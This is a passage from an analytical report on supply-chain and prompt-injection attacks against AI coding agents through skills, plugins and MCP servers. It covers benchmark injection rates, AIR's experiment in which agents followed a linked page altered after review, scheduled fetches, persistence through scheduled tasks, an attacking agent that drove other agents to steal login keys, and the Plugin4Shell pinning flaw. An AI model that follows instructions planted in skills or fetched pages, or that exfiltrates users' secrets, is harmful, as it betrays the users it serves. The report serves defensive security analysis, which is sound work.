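| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 19.4% |

The two columns use different sets of instructions and different models as judges, so the increases are only approximate. The position of the malicious line in the file had a large effect, while the user's task had little. An attacker can therefore make a malicious skill more effective by moving one line, without knowing what users will ask the agent to do.

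In the other 126 pairs, whether the instruction is harmful depends on context. For example, copying a file to a backup server is appropriate if the company uses that server, but it leaks data if an attacker owns it. Schmotz and colleagues tested these pairs with no rule about the action, with a rule allowing it, and with a rule forbidding it. With no rule, the models carried out the instruction in 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases.

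These rates are higher than most of those for plainly harmful instructions, but they don't all show clear failures. Without a rule, an agent that performs an ordinary-looking backup may be doing what its user wants. The tests in which a rule forbade the action are better evidence of a security problem. The rule reduced the rate for most models but did not bring it to zero, and it barely affected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some Claude models became less likely to act when a rule explicitly allowed the action.

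### Results on newer models

Researchers have run related tests on some successors to the models in that table. *SkillSecurer* (September 2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites a test in which attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 34% to 57% of the time. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) compared malicious skills with injections in web pages. It found that a model that resisted all 140 handwritten attacks in a browser could still fail when a similar attack came in a skill. High scores against malicious web pages therefore do not show that an agent can handle skills safely.

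The most recent results come from *One Skill, Two Masters* (Hao, Min and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on Claude Sonnet 5.5 using 25 of SKILL-INJECT's tasks. An attack modelled on SKILL-INJECT's scripts caused the intended harm at least once in two tries in 44.7% of cases. Sonnet 5.5 read the added code in about half of the runs and voiced suspicion about as often. The paper's own, more carefully designed attack succeeded in 71.8% of cases. On a larger set of tasks, that attack succeeded 77.9% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, 85.8% against GPT-6 Luna and 71.0% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

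The scores of 46.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 44.7% for Sonnet 5.5 don't show whether Sonnet has improved, because the newer test allowed two tries and used different harmful actions, such as changing a field in a fake business record. Even the same model's score can vary considerably. *Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) gives Sonnet 4.5 a rate of 36.0% on another selection of SKILL-INJECT's attacks. Simple attacks clearly still work on recent models, and better ones work more often.

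### From a benchmark rate to a real infection

A success rate of 46% does not mean that 46% of users will get malware. In a benchmark, the malicious skill is already installed and the task suits it. For a malicious instruction in a real skill, the chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(installed) × P(used, if installed) × P(instruction carried out, if used).

Suppose a user picks one skill at random, the agent always uses it, and the agent carries out malicious instructions 46.3% of the time, as Sonnet 4.5 did in SKILL-INJECT. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' confirmed count, the chance of harm is about 0.07%. With Koi's figure of 11.9%, it is about 5.5%. The estimates differ by a factor of about 75, depending on the marketplace and how malicious skills are counted. Real users don't choose at random, so attackers imitate well-known brands and popular names.

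For an attack to work, the agent also has to use the installed skill. *Surviving the Router* (2026) tests attacks in which a malicious skill must first be selected from a pool of about 80,000. In one of Hao and colleagues' runs, Sonnet 5.5 improved a user's database code without touching the malicious skill. The attack failed, but the model had not detected anything. *SkillHarm* (2026) therefore reports separate figures for overall attack success, attack success when the agent engages with the malicious file, and explicit refusal. An agent with a low overall attack success rate may have ignored the file, and could still be vulnerable on a task that needs it.

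A benchmark can also understate the danger. Schmotz and colleagues used fairly simple attacks and expect a real attacker could do better by tailoring one to a particular task and agent. More importantly, their rates cover only attacks in which the model decides whether to act. A model with a perfect score would not have stopped the load-time upload in Datadog's test or kept a person from pasting a ClawHavoc command into a terminal.

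Nobody has published a count of the machines infected through ClawHavoc. The closest figure from Antiy is 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious packages that were still available in early February.

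## Instructions fetched from the web at run time and on a schedule

A skill can contain nothing harmful and still let an attacker run code, because its instructions can send the agent to a web page for the next steps. Suppose a skill for filling in tax forms tells the agent to read the current filing rules on a certain website before it starts. This is sensible if the tax authority runs the website, since the rules change every year, but an attacker who runs it can use the page to tell the agent to install a "form checker" first. The agent has as much reason to follow that instruction as one written in the skill itself.

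Malicious skills on ClawHub also relied on outside pages. Unit 42 describes attacks on Mac users that went through public paste sites, where anyone can post text. A reviewer who opened one of those links could see the malicious command, but would find nothing if the page was harmless during the review and changed afterwards. A hash of the skill's files would not expose the change either, because the files stay the same.

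### AIR's landing-page skill

The security company AIR tried this on real users and published the results on 22 June 2026 in *The Story of Skills*, by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo. They built a skill called brand-landingpage for people such as marketers and designers. It interviews the user about a brand, then produces a landing page using Google's design tool Stitch. Hoffman and Nevo say the preparation took less than an hour.

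The instruction file was still on GitHub in September, when Hoppe analysed it in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026). He found that it was competent work, with clear phases and reference files, and contained no download command or hidden script.

The first phase sets up the connection to Stitch. The agent has to read the online documentation for Stitch's SDK, the code library that lets other programs use the tool, and treat that documentation as "the ground truth". If the library is missing, the agent installs it. It then checks that the user has an access key and makes one small test call. If the call fails, the agent should look for the cause and try once more before involving the user. The agent must also handle the technical details of installation by itself and never display the key.

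Each of these instructions has a good reason. A new library changes often, so its current documentation is more reliable than what a model learned in training. A designer probably doesn't want to answer questions about package managers, and nobody should print an access key on screen. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write the same guide.

The problem was in two links at the bottom of the file. They were labeled as Stitch documentation but pointed to a domain that had Stitch in its name and belonged to AIR. The real Stitch is a Google tool on a Google domain. Hoppe thinks a reader who doesn't already know the right address has no chance of noticing, which is a slight overstatement, because a reviewer could search for Stitch and compare the addresses. But she would have to do this for every link in every skill, even when the page behind it looked right. At first, these links did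 lead to the genuine Stitch documentation.

To get people to install the skill, AIR submitted it to a marketplace repository on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). The repository held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to show approval. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days. Stars belong to a whole repository, so the new skill immediately appeared with the stars that earlier contributors' work had earned. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement. The scanners it tested, from Cisco, NVIDIA and the skills catalogue skills.sh, all marked the skill as safe because they examined its files but not the page it linked to.

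Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to include instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR. AIR used these messages to count the agents it had reached, which totaled about 26,000, including some on corporate accounts.

Hoppe argues that users gave permission for all this when they installed the skill. Whether they did depends on the harness. An instruction not to bother the user affects what the model asks, but it doesn't switch off the harness's permission check. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the user would still have to approve the download. But a designer who found the skill through Instagram would have little reason to refuse, because she would expect a download while the agent was setting up a design tool.

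### What the 26,000 figure shows

AIR has a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills, which its report promotes at the end. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the total, the presence of corporate accounts, or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent.

Hoppe worked from AIR's report and from the traces the experiment left on GitHub, and he marks which statements come only from the company. The best of this evidence is the skill file, which anyone can read. It contains no malicious code, but it includes an instruction for the agent to install whatever the documentation requires, and its links lead to the wrong domain. Readers would need AIR's server records to check what the page contained after the change or how many agents fetched it.

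Even if AIR's records are accurate, it's unclear exactly what AIR counted. Each message shows that the script ran and found an email address. But the same person could have used the skill on two computers, or a security team could have run it on a test machine, and The Hacker News doesn't say whether AIR removed duplicates. The figure also isn't a success rate, because it leaves out agents that read the changed page and refused to run the script.

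The claim of full control goes beyond the evidence. A malicious script could have read files or reached a company's internal systems only where the agent had access to them. An agent in a sandbox would have given an attacker much less access than one running with all of its user's rights.

The evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for AIR's numbers. The Hacker News says that others have independently shown that scanners don't check the pages a skill links to, and that real campaigns had used the same trick for months. It adds that Anthropic warns in its own documentation about skills that fetch content from outside addresses, because that content can change after someone has vetted the skill. Ory's *From Static Skill Scans to Runtime Agent Control* summarises AIR's argument in similar terms, saying that a skill's effective content includes the pages it refers to, so a single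 scan captures that content at only one moment. Ory also benefits from this conclusion, because it sells a product that checks agents' actions as they happen, but the conclusion follows from how skills work and doesn't depend on AIR's count.

This also affects counts of malicious skills. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and confirmed malicious instructions in 76. AIR's skill would probably have passed as harmless because its own text contained no attack. Snyk's accompanying *Technical Report* (2026) does treat downloads from unknown or untrusted domains as a critical risk. That rule could catch a link like AIR's, but only if the scanner or reviewer recognised that the domain was not Google's.

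### Links that change hands

AIR owned its domain from the start, but an attacker can also take over an address that an honest author put in a skill. Domain registrations expire when the owner stops paying, and anyone can then register the name. The skill's files stay the same, and its author may not know that someone else now controls part of the instructions.

AIR says it has also done this, in a later project called SkillJacking. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* reports that 925 available skills took prompts or dependencies from dead links. AIR registered those links and, in Sequoia's words, "took control" of about 134,000 agents that had installed the skills. Sequoia has invested in AIR and is repeating the company's own figures. Registering a link lets the new owner decide what it returns, but to control an agent this way, the owner still needs the agent to use the skill, fetch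 the link and act on what it finds. The 134,000 is better understood as the number of agents exposed, or about 145 per skill on average.

Some skills link to domains that their authors never owned. Authors often put a made-up web address in an example as a placeholder for readers to replace with their own. A few names, such as example.com, are reserved for this purpose, but anyone can register most others. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found placeholder domains that were sending visitors to scams. They appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills.

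These redirects were cloaked, meaning the website showed them only to certain visitors. The finding doesn't show that any agent followed malicious instructions from such a page. But cloaking would help that kind of attack, because the page's owner could show a harmless version to a scanner and a malicious one to an agent. If the owner later restored the harmless version, an investigator would need the agent's own logs to find out what it had read.

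### What a schedule adds

In AIR's experiment, nothing could happen until a user asked for a landing page. A scheduled task starts at set times without a new request. For example, an agent might summarize the user's new emails at seven every morning.

A scheduled agent task can start in several ways, and the details vary between products. With a heartbeat, the agent's harness runs the model at regular intervals and gives it a standing list of things to check. Cron, a scheduler on Linux and similar operating systems, runs commands at set times, and one of those commands can start an agent. A hosted scheduled agent runs on a provider's computers, so it works even when the user's laptop is off.

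| Type | What starts it | What the model receives | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The agent's harness | A standing task list, often with memory from earlier sessions | Whatever the agent can normally reach |
| Cron job that starts an agent | The operating system | A saved prompt and the project's standing instructions | Files and accounts available to the user who created the job |
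| Hosted scheduled agent | The provider's servers | A saved prompt and any skills or connectors attached to the task | A machine in the cloud and the accounts the user has connected |

If an agent starts each run with a fresh context, a malicious instruction from a web page disappears when the run ends, unless the agent saved it. An instruction saved to memory can influence what the agent does days later, when the page it came from is no longer in the context.

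Usually, nobody is watching when a scheduled task runs. If the agent tries to install something, the harness has to rely on permissions the user gave earlier, use a classifier to decide, or stop. A morning summary that stops for approval at seven won't be ready when the user gets up at eight. Users therefore have a reason to grant broad permissions before they know what the agent will read.

A schedule also raises one factor in the rough formula for harm from a malicious skill: the chance that the agent uses the skill once it is installed. A landing-page skill may go unused for months, but a skill on the agent's schedule is almost certain to be used as long as the machine is running.

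### Moltbook's four-hour check

Moltbook, new in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents post and comment while people watch. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent joins. The user sends the agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's website, which contains instructions to download the skill's files, register an account and add an entry to the agent's list of periodic tasks. If at least four hours have passed since the last check, the entry directs the agent to fetch a page from Moltbook, follow its instructions and record the time.

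The user's only decision is to send the link. After that, whoever controls the website decides what the agent reads at each check. That could be the site's owner, a later buyer, or an attacker who has broken into the server. Willison sees the danger in this design as the owner turning against users or someone compromising the site.

Installation saves a copy of the page to the agent's disk, but the scheduled entry makes the agent fetch the live version from the website. If the entry pointed to the local copy, the user could read exactly what the agent would follow, and later changes to the website would have no effect. The live version also has a legitimate use, because it gives Moltbook an easy way to tell agents about a new feature or a corrected bug.

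A check every four hours means six fetches a day, or up to 2,190 a year. The real number is probably lower, since four hours is the minimum gap and a switched-off computer makes no checks.

The same interval determines how many agents a short compromise would reach. Suppose the page is malicious for *T* hours and each agent fetches it every *G* hours, with the agents' checks spread evenly over time. The share of agents that fetch the malicious version is

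share reached = min(1, *T*/*G*).

With *G* at four hours, a one-hour compromise reaches a quarter of the agents that keep to the schedule, and a four-hour compromise reaches all of them. Moltbook's home page showed a count of 32,912 agents when Willison wrote about it. If all of them had kept to the schedule, a one-hour compromise would have reached about 8,200. This is an upper estimate, because some agents had probably stopped running or never added the entry.

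An agent that fetches the page doesn't necessarily run the attacker's code, but the attacker gets another try at every check. If each try had a 10% chance of success and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in a day of six checks would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. In practice the tries would not be fully independent, since a model that refuses a text once is more likely to refuse it again, but the attacker could change the text between checks to improve the odds.

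Agents on Moltbook also read posts by other agents, which gives outsiders a weaker way to reach them. Willison quotes a post in which an agent explains how it gained remote control of its user's Android phone and links to a setup guide, which he found useful. An attacker could publish a similar guide with a malicious installation step. The attacker would have to persuade the model to follow it, because agents have a standing instruction to follow the scheduled page but not other agents' posts.

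Willison was warning about what the design of the scheduled page would allow, and his post doesn't show any mass abuse of it. He wrote when the site was new, so the post can't establish what happened later. AIR's experiment comes closer to showing that large numbers of agents will act on a changed page, but it didn't use a schedule and its numbers are unconfirmed.

### Skills that replace their own files

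A skill can tell the agent to fetch a page and follow it, which leaves the skill's files unchanged, or to download a new instruction file and save it over the old one. The tax-form skill might have the agent do the latter every January to get that year's version. Moltbook's installation instructions tell the agent to download the skill's files from the website directly to disk, so an agent that repeated them later would replace its files with whatever the website then returned.

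A malicious change lasts longer when an agent saves fetched instructions as a skill file. If an attacker controls a website for one hour before the owner repairs it, an agent that only fetches and follows the page will get the harmless text at its next check. But if the agent saved the attacker's version, it will keep using that version until something replaces it, even if it never contacts the website again.

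Replacing a skill's SKILL.md file can also give an attacker more power than changing an ordinary web page that the agent fetches. The model reads a web page and decides what to do, but a downloaded SKILL.md file can contain specially marked commands that Claude Code runs while the skill loads. The next use of the skill can then run the attacker's code without a decision by the model. The new file can also change the skill's description.

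A replaced file is easier to detect than a changed web page, because its hash no longer matches the one from installation. But when a skill regularly updates itself, a new hash is normal, and the user has to read the new version to know whether the change is malicious.

Self-modifying skills exist outside experiments. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET found some in an analysis of nearly 900,000 skills. The article doesn't give their number or explain how they changed themselves, and it doesn't class them all as malicious. ESET judged over 3,000 of all the skills it analyzed to be malicious (roughly 0.3%), compared with about 600 of the 60,000 it had scanned by March (roughly 1%).

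Combining replacement with a schedule gives even broader access. Suppose a user installs a skill that sets up a daily job to update the agent and all its other skills. She gets corrections automatically, but she has also allowed every publisher whose skill she uses to put new instructions or code on her machine within a day.

### Scheduled tasks that survive removal

An attacker can also use a scheduled task to keep access to a machine after the original attack ends, which security researchers call persistence. If the attacker has run only one command, deleting the skill, ending the session or repairing the web page may cut them off. To prevent this, the attacker can use that command to create a task that restarts their program every day.

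If the attack came from a skill that posed as an auto-updater, removing the skill deletes the instructions that started the attack but leaves the scheduled task in place. Even a user who checks her scheduled tasks may keep it, because she asked for an updater and expects to find one there.

If the operating system starts a scheduled task that runs an ordinary program, the model is not involved. Neither switching to a model that resists prompt injection nor uninstalling the agent would stop the program. A tampered Claude Code extension planted startup entries, which serve a similar purpose.

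Malicious text in a web page could also cause an agent to add to its own task list an entry that fetches a certain address every few hours, much like Moltbook's. The model then receives this entry together with the user's real standing tasks and may have no sign that it came from a stranger. Meged used a similar step in his attack on OpenAI's build system, where text from a public issue ended up in a file that the next agent loaded as instructions.

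This kind of foothold doesn't require a malicious program on the disk, so an antivirus scanner may find nothing. The attacker can change the instructions between checks by editing one web page. But this method is less dependable than a task scheduled in the operating system. The model may refuse the instructions, the user can read the plain-language entry, and the checks stop if the user uninstalls the agent.

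A hosted agent's schedule is stored in the user's account with the provider, so the task would still run after she wiped her laptop, with access to any email or file storage she had connected. To remove the task, she has to delete it from that account. A task on any of these schedulers can also reinstall a skill that the user has just deleted, so she may have to stop the task before she deletes the skill.

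## Automatic updates of skills, plugins and MCP servers

For most skills and plugins, either the harness downloads updates or the user runs one command that updates everything she has installed. Both methods can deliver malicious code in the same way they deliver bug fixes.

### How a safe extension becomes unsafe

The simplest way for an installed skill to become malicious is for its author to change it. An attacker can publish a useful skill, wait for people to install it, and then add malicious instructions. An honest author can also sell or hand over a project to someone who adds them.

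In an account takeover, an attacker uses an innocent author's account to publish malicious code. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacking AI agent, hackerbot-claw, broke into the build system of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. The agent stole the credentials for publishing in an extension marketplace and released a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension silently started every major coding agent it could use, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with the most permissive settings, and prompted them to collect the user's login keys and send them out. The attacker therefore didn't need to write a program to search for the keys.

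Stolen accounts are not hard to get. *Hackers Use 4,837 Stolen GitHub Accounts to Target 61,764 Repositories* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a campaign to steal credentials, cloud keys and access tokens from developers in general. If any of the stolen accounts also published a plugin, the attackers could have used it to reach that plugin's users.

In the third case, neither the extension's author nor its files change, but an attacker compromises something it depends on. Red Hat (2026) gives the example of a skill that invokes a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user agreed to install the skill but never considered the other parts separately. Even a small risk per part adds up. If an extension relies on *n* packages and each has an independent chance *p* of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised is

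P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a user has 100 packages and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and a compromised package harms the user only if her machine fetches the bad version.

### The update cycle

Suppose a developer has installed a plugin that turns meeting notes into task lists. The plugin's author releases a new version by pushing changes to its repository. What happens next depends on how the marketplace lists the plugin.

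If the listing points to the repository's main branch, which holds the current state of the project, the new version is available at once. The listing can instead name one commit by its hash, which identifies an exact snapshot of the files. Users then keep getting that snapshot until the marketplace's maintainer changes the listing. Anthropic lists specific commits in its community marketplace, where third-party plugins must first pass automated validation and safety screening.

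The marketplace's list of plugins changes too. Anthropic tells maintainers to update a marketplace by pushing changes to its repository, and users then refresh their local copies. With auto-update on, Claude Code refreshes them automatically when it starts. According to Open Skill Index's unofficial guide, *Claude-skill-registry managing-marketplaces*, Claude Code always takes the newest version of the list, even if the list pins its plugins to specific versions.

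Claude Code stores each version of a plugin in a separate folder. The guide shows folders labelled with the version number from the plugin's settings file or, for official plugins, with a commit hash. Git, the program that tracks changes in a repository, calculates the hash from the content. The plugin's author types the version number, so two different sets of files can both be called 4.0.3.

If a marketplace uses pins, its maintainer can read the changes before moving the pin. The developer can read them after the update notice appears, but by then the new files are already on her disk.

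According to Red Hat's guide, plugin updates have no version pinning and no content hash, so anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the main branch at that moment. This fairly describes a marketplace that follows branches, but it is too broad for Claude Code as a whole, since Anthropic's community marketplace pins every plugin.

Agents also differ in whether they update extensions by default. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code does so for most official Anthropic marketplaces and no others. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (RCE is remote code execution) reports a broader claim by AIR that background updates are the default in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For Claude Code, Anthropic's account is more precise and should take precedence.

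Company administrators can turn on automatic updates for individual plugin marketplaces in GitHub Copilot, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026). The setting works in the Copilot app, its command-line version and VS Code, and the company's list of permitted marketplaces still applies.

| Agent and source of the extension | Automatic updates |
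|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's official marketplaces | On by default for most |
| Claude Code, third-party and local marketplaces | Off by default |
| Codex | On by default, according to AIR |
| GitHub Copilot, company-managed marketplaces | On where an administrator enables them |

Managed updates let a company fix a faulty plugin on every developer's machine without each developer having to act. But one administrator's decision about a marketplace can also deliver a malicious version to all of those machines.

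### Servers that update when they start

A local MCP server can change from one day to the next even if it has no updater. The user's settings contain a command that starts the server, and this command often calls a package runner, which downloads a package and runs it in one step. npx does this for npm packages and uvx for Python packages.

If the command names a package without a version, the runner chooses the version. It may reuse a copy saved from an earlier launch, but on a new machine, or after the user clears the saved copies, it normally fetches the newest release. If the settings specify the latest version, the runner checks for a newer one at every launch. The user may see only that her calendar tools are available again. Comparing her settings with last month's would not reveal the new version, because the settings are the same.

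Naming an exact version of an MCP server prevents only some automatic updates, because the server's dependencies can still change. A package usually lists its dependencies as ranges, such as "version 2 or later", and the runner picks a release within each range when it builds a fresh copy.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a common way to call models from different companies. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which also compromised Trivy and dozens of npm packages. ThreatCluster says that automated tools installed compromised libraries without anyone intending it. But ThreatCluster only summarises other reports, and its remark doesn't indicate how many tools were involved or how many were agents.

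Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch discovered the malicious LiteLLM release after his computer ran out of memory and crashed. He had been using an MCP server in the code editor Cursor, and that server had pulled in LiteLLM as a dependency. He hadn't chosen to install the new version, and the attacker didn't have to manipulate a model into installing it. A bug in the malware caused the crash, and without that bug he might not have noticed anything.

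LiteLLM's ordinary users faced the same malicious release, so the attack wasn't specific to agents. But the MCP server could put the library on a machine without the owner knowing.

A remote MCP server runs on the publisher's computers, so the publisher can replace its code at any time without updating a package on the user's machine. The user's agent receives new tool descriptions or different results the next time it connects. The new code can't directly run on the user's machine, but a changed description may lead the model to run a command there. Since the user has no copy of the server's code, she can't compare the new version with an earlier one.

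### Skills that turned malicious after people installed them

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attacks that researchers at the security company Zenity found on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers cloned real skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had built up downloads. They then added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, package them with details of the machine, and send them out.

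One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Zenity, which presented the research at the Black Hat conference, stresses that this is the number of downloads, not victims, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes the same. Some users installed the skills while the skills were still harmless, and were at risk only if they later received the changed version and their agent followed it. Zenity couldn't say how many people lost credentials.

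The researchers also found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour. About 30% of the dangerous skills used Claude Code and OpenClaw to put malware on the user's machine. Hundreds of skill names were reserved but had no content, and Zenity believes attackers were keeping them for later. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but users still had to delete their own copies.

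Orca Security tested a similar approach on an unnamed marketplace that it calls one of the most prominent for skills. The marketplace scanned a skill when it was first listed and again only after it reached a certain popularity. Orca submitted a harmless skill, waited for the scan to finish, and then added malicious instructions to the skill's repository, but the marketplace kept displaying the clean result.

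Orca then made the skill look popular by sending the marketplace a few thousand false install messages. The marketplace counted installs from messages that anyone could send, without checking that an installation had taken place. The false messages helped the skill reach the marketplace's home page, and real users installed it. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill.

This first test reached new users, who received the changed version when they installed it. To reach existing users, Orca relied on the marketplace's update command, which updated every installed skill at once. The command didn't show what had changed, and users couldn't update one skill by itself or keep one at a fixed version, so anyone who wanted a fix for one skill also had to accept any changes to all the others.

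A skill could replace another author's skill, because installing a skill silently overwrote any existing one with the same name. Orca published a harmless-looking skill that told the agent to install a second one, which overwrote a widely used skill from the marketplace's own operator. Users ended up with Orca's version even though the operator hadn't changed its skill or lost control of its account.

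Orca says all three of its attacks ran code on real users' machines. Its test code sent back only each machine's network address and name, and Orca publishes part of the log. This is good evidence that the method works outside a laboratory. But Orca gives no total and no separate result for the update attack, so the test doesn't show how many installed skills turned malicious through an update. Orca, like Zenity, sells security products for AI systems.

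Orca's findings about fake installs are a reason to treat Zenity's 1.7 million figure with caution. Orca doesn't identify its marketplace as skills.sh, so skills.sh may not have had the same weakness. Still, an attacker who wants a skill to look popular has a strong reason to inflate its count, and a registry's total can't prove how many machines received the skill.

### Repositories that change hands

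Accounts of AIR's SkillJacking project agree on the totals of 925 skills and 134,000 agents but differ on what happened. Sequoia says AIR registered dead links that the skills used. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* says the skills "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them. Help Net Security says AIR found skills that had been hijacked, which could mean that criminals had already hijacked them.

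Sequoia's version fits AIR's if the dead links pointed to abandoned repositories. For example, an author might delete a GitHub account that a skill still links to, and somebody else might then register the same name. On that reading, AIR carried out the takeovers to show they were possible, and the figures would measure how many skills were open to takeover, not 925 criminal attacks. AIR's wording is unclear on this point, and no independent count of the skills or agents is available.

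SkillJacking gives the attacker an advantage over stealing an account, because an owner who abandoned a repository two years ago probably isn't watching it. The owner of a stolen account may notice strange activity and lock the attacker out.

### Plugin4Shell

A marketplace can guard against such changes by pinning a plugin to a reviewed commit. If the author or an attacker later changes the repository, users should still get the reviewed files. Plugin4Shell, which AIR disclosed on 17 September 2026, broke this protection in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

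All four agents requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check that they had received it. Git can retrieve something else in the same repository if its name is ambiguous with the commit's. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could use this to make the agent install different code and still record it as matching the pin. Gemini CLI had a different form of the fault, with the same result.

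The missing step was to check that the fetched commit was the pinned one and stop if it wasn't. Constantin (2026) says in *Plugin4Shell* that this takes one line of code.

The attack worked even if the marketplace's operator was honest, as long as a plugin's author turned malicious, someone stole a maintainer's account, or a repository changed owners. AIR says it demonstrated the attack on all four agents.

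AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because of automatic updates. When a marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit, an agent with background updates fetches that commit and repeats the faulty step. A developer who installed a plugin months ago could therefore receive malicious code without doing anything. But the attacker had to wait for the marketplace to move the pin, which a maintainer would normally do after the author released a new version. Even a careful review of that version wouldn't have helped, because the agent installed different code.

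Many of the "millions of agents affected" in AIR's title were running plugins that the attack could not reach. The form of the attack that affected Claude Code, Codex and Copilot worked only if the plugin's host allowed the ambiguous names. GitHub does not allow them, but Bitbucket and repositories on a company's own server do. A Claude Code user could receive the code without doing anything only if the plugin also came through a marketplace with automatic updates turned on. Anthropic leaves those updates off by default for third-party marketplaces.

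AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the company had launched publicly two weeks earlier with $50 million in funding and a firewall for agent extensions. AIR's commercial interest casts little doubt on the flaw itself, because two vendors changed their products in response.

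AIR showed takeovers in one project and the failure of pinning in another, and on that basis says that the full chain of attack "is proven end to end". But it demonstrated the two separately, and the skills in its earlier projects did not spread by getting past a pin. Help Net Security's report mentions no real attack that used Plugin4Shell.

### How the vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), published on 6 October, compares AIR's account with the vendors' public pages as they stood on 27 September.

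| Agent | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August | The list of changes includes verification of plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No matching change found |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

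Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes, which users read to decide whether an update is urgent, did not mention it. They covered matters such as dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed. By 18 September, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Many companies use these numbers to track which software to update, so without one they are more likely to overlook an old copy of Claude Code or Codex.

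GitHub responded that its platform already prevents people from creating the ambiguous names, according to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. This protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, where GitHub's rule has no effect. GitHub states in its reference for the command-line version that a pinned installation is safe from later changes to branches. For plugins on other hosts, that protection depended on a check that the program didn't make.

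Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, so anyone who keeps using it remains exposed. Google recommends its newer agent, Antigravity, which Help Net Security says doesn't use the kind of plugin pinning this attack bypasses. Switching to Antigravity removes this flaw, but an agent without pins doesn't guarantee that a plugin will stay at the version someone reviewed, so users would need another way to control changes.

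### Whether Plugin4Shell was the first

AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". It argues that earlier research targeted the model or the agent, while Plugin4Shell targets the route by which extensions reach them.

In August 2025, Check Point Research disclosed a flaw in Cursor called MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). Developers who work on a project together often share a settings file that lists its MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked a user to approve each server once, but tied that approval to the server's name. Anyone who could edit the shared file could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one under the same name. Cursor would then run the new command whenever the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

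Cursor fixed this by asking for approval again after any change to the entry. In both flaws, the attacker replaced something that someone had already reviewed, and the software kept applying the earlier approval. Both changes arrived through a repository that the victim already used.

MCPoison affected one product and involved a shared project, while Plugin4Shell affected plugin marketplaces in four products. AIR may therefore have found the first known flaw that defeated commit pins in several coding agents at once, but it did not find the first supply-chain vulnerability in agents, as it claims. Other researchers had also used the term "supply chain" before. SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* describes an April 2026 report in which OX Security, a company that sells software supply-chain protection, called a design weakness in the Model Context Protocol "The Mother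 of All AI Supply Chains".

### Extensions that were malicious from the start

Malicious updates are only part of the problem, and possibly a small part. OX Security examined 542,207 open-source components across npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so users had no earlier, clean version to return to.

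The article doesn't say what the 82% is a share of. OX gives percentages of "flagged MCP servers" elsewhere in the article, so the figure probably refers to the servers it found suspicious, or to a smaller group it confirmed as malicious. In either case, up to 18% of the group may have turned malicious later. It is very unlikely that four out of five of all MCP servers are malicious, though a reader could take the figure that way because it comes just after two others about MCP servers.

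OX may also have first observed a server some time after it was published. Suppose a developer released a harmless server in March, an attacker took over the account in May, and OX first looked at the server in July. OX would record it as malicious from its first observed version, although its users had received a malicious update. A study of about four months would also miss a server that an attacker planned to change a year after release. Both effects would make late changes look rarer than they are.

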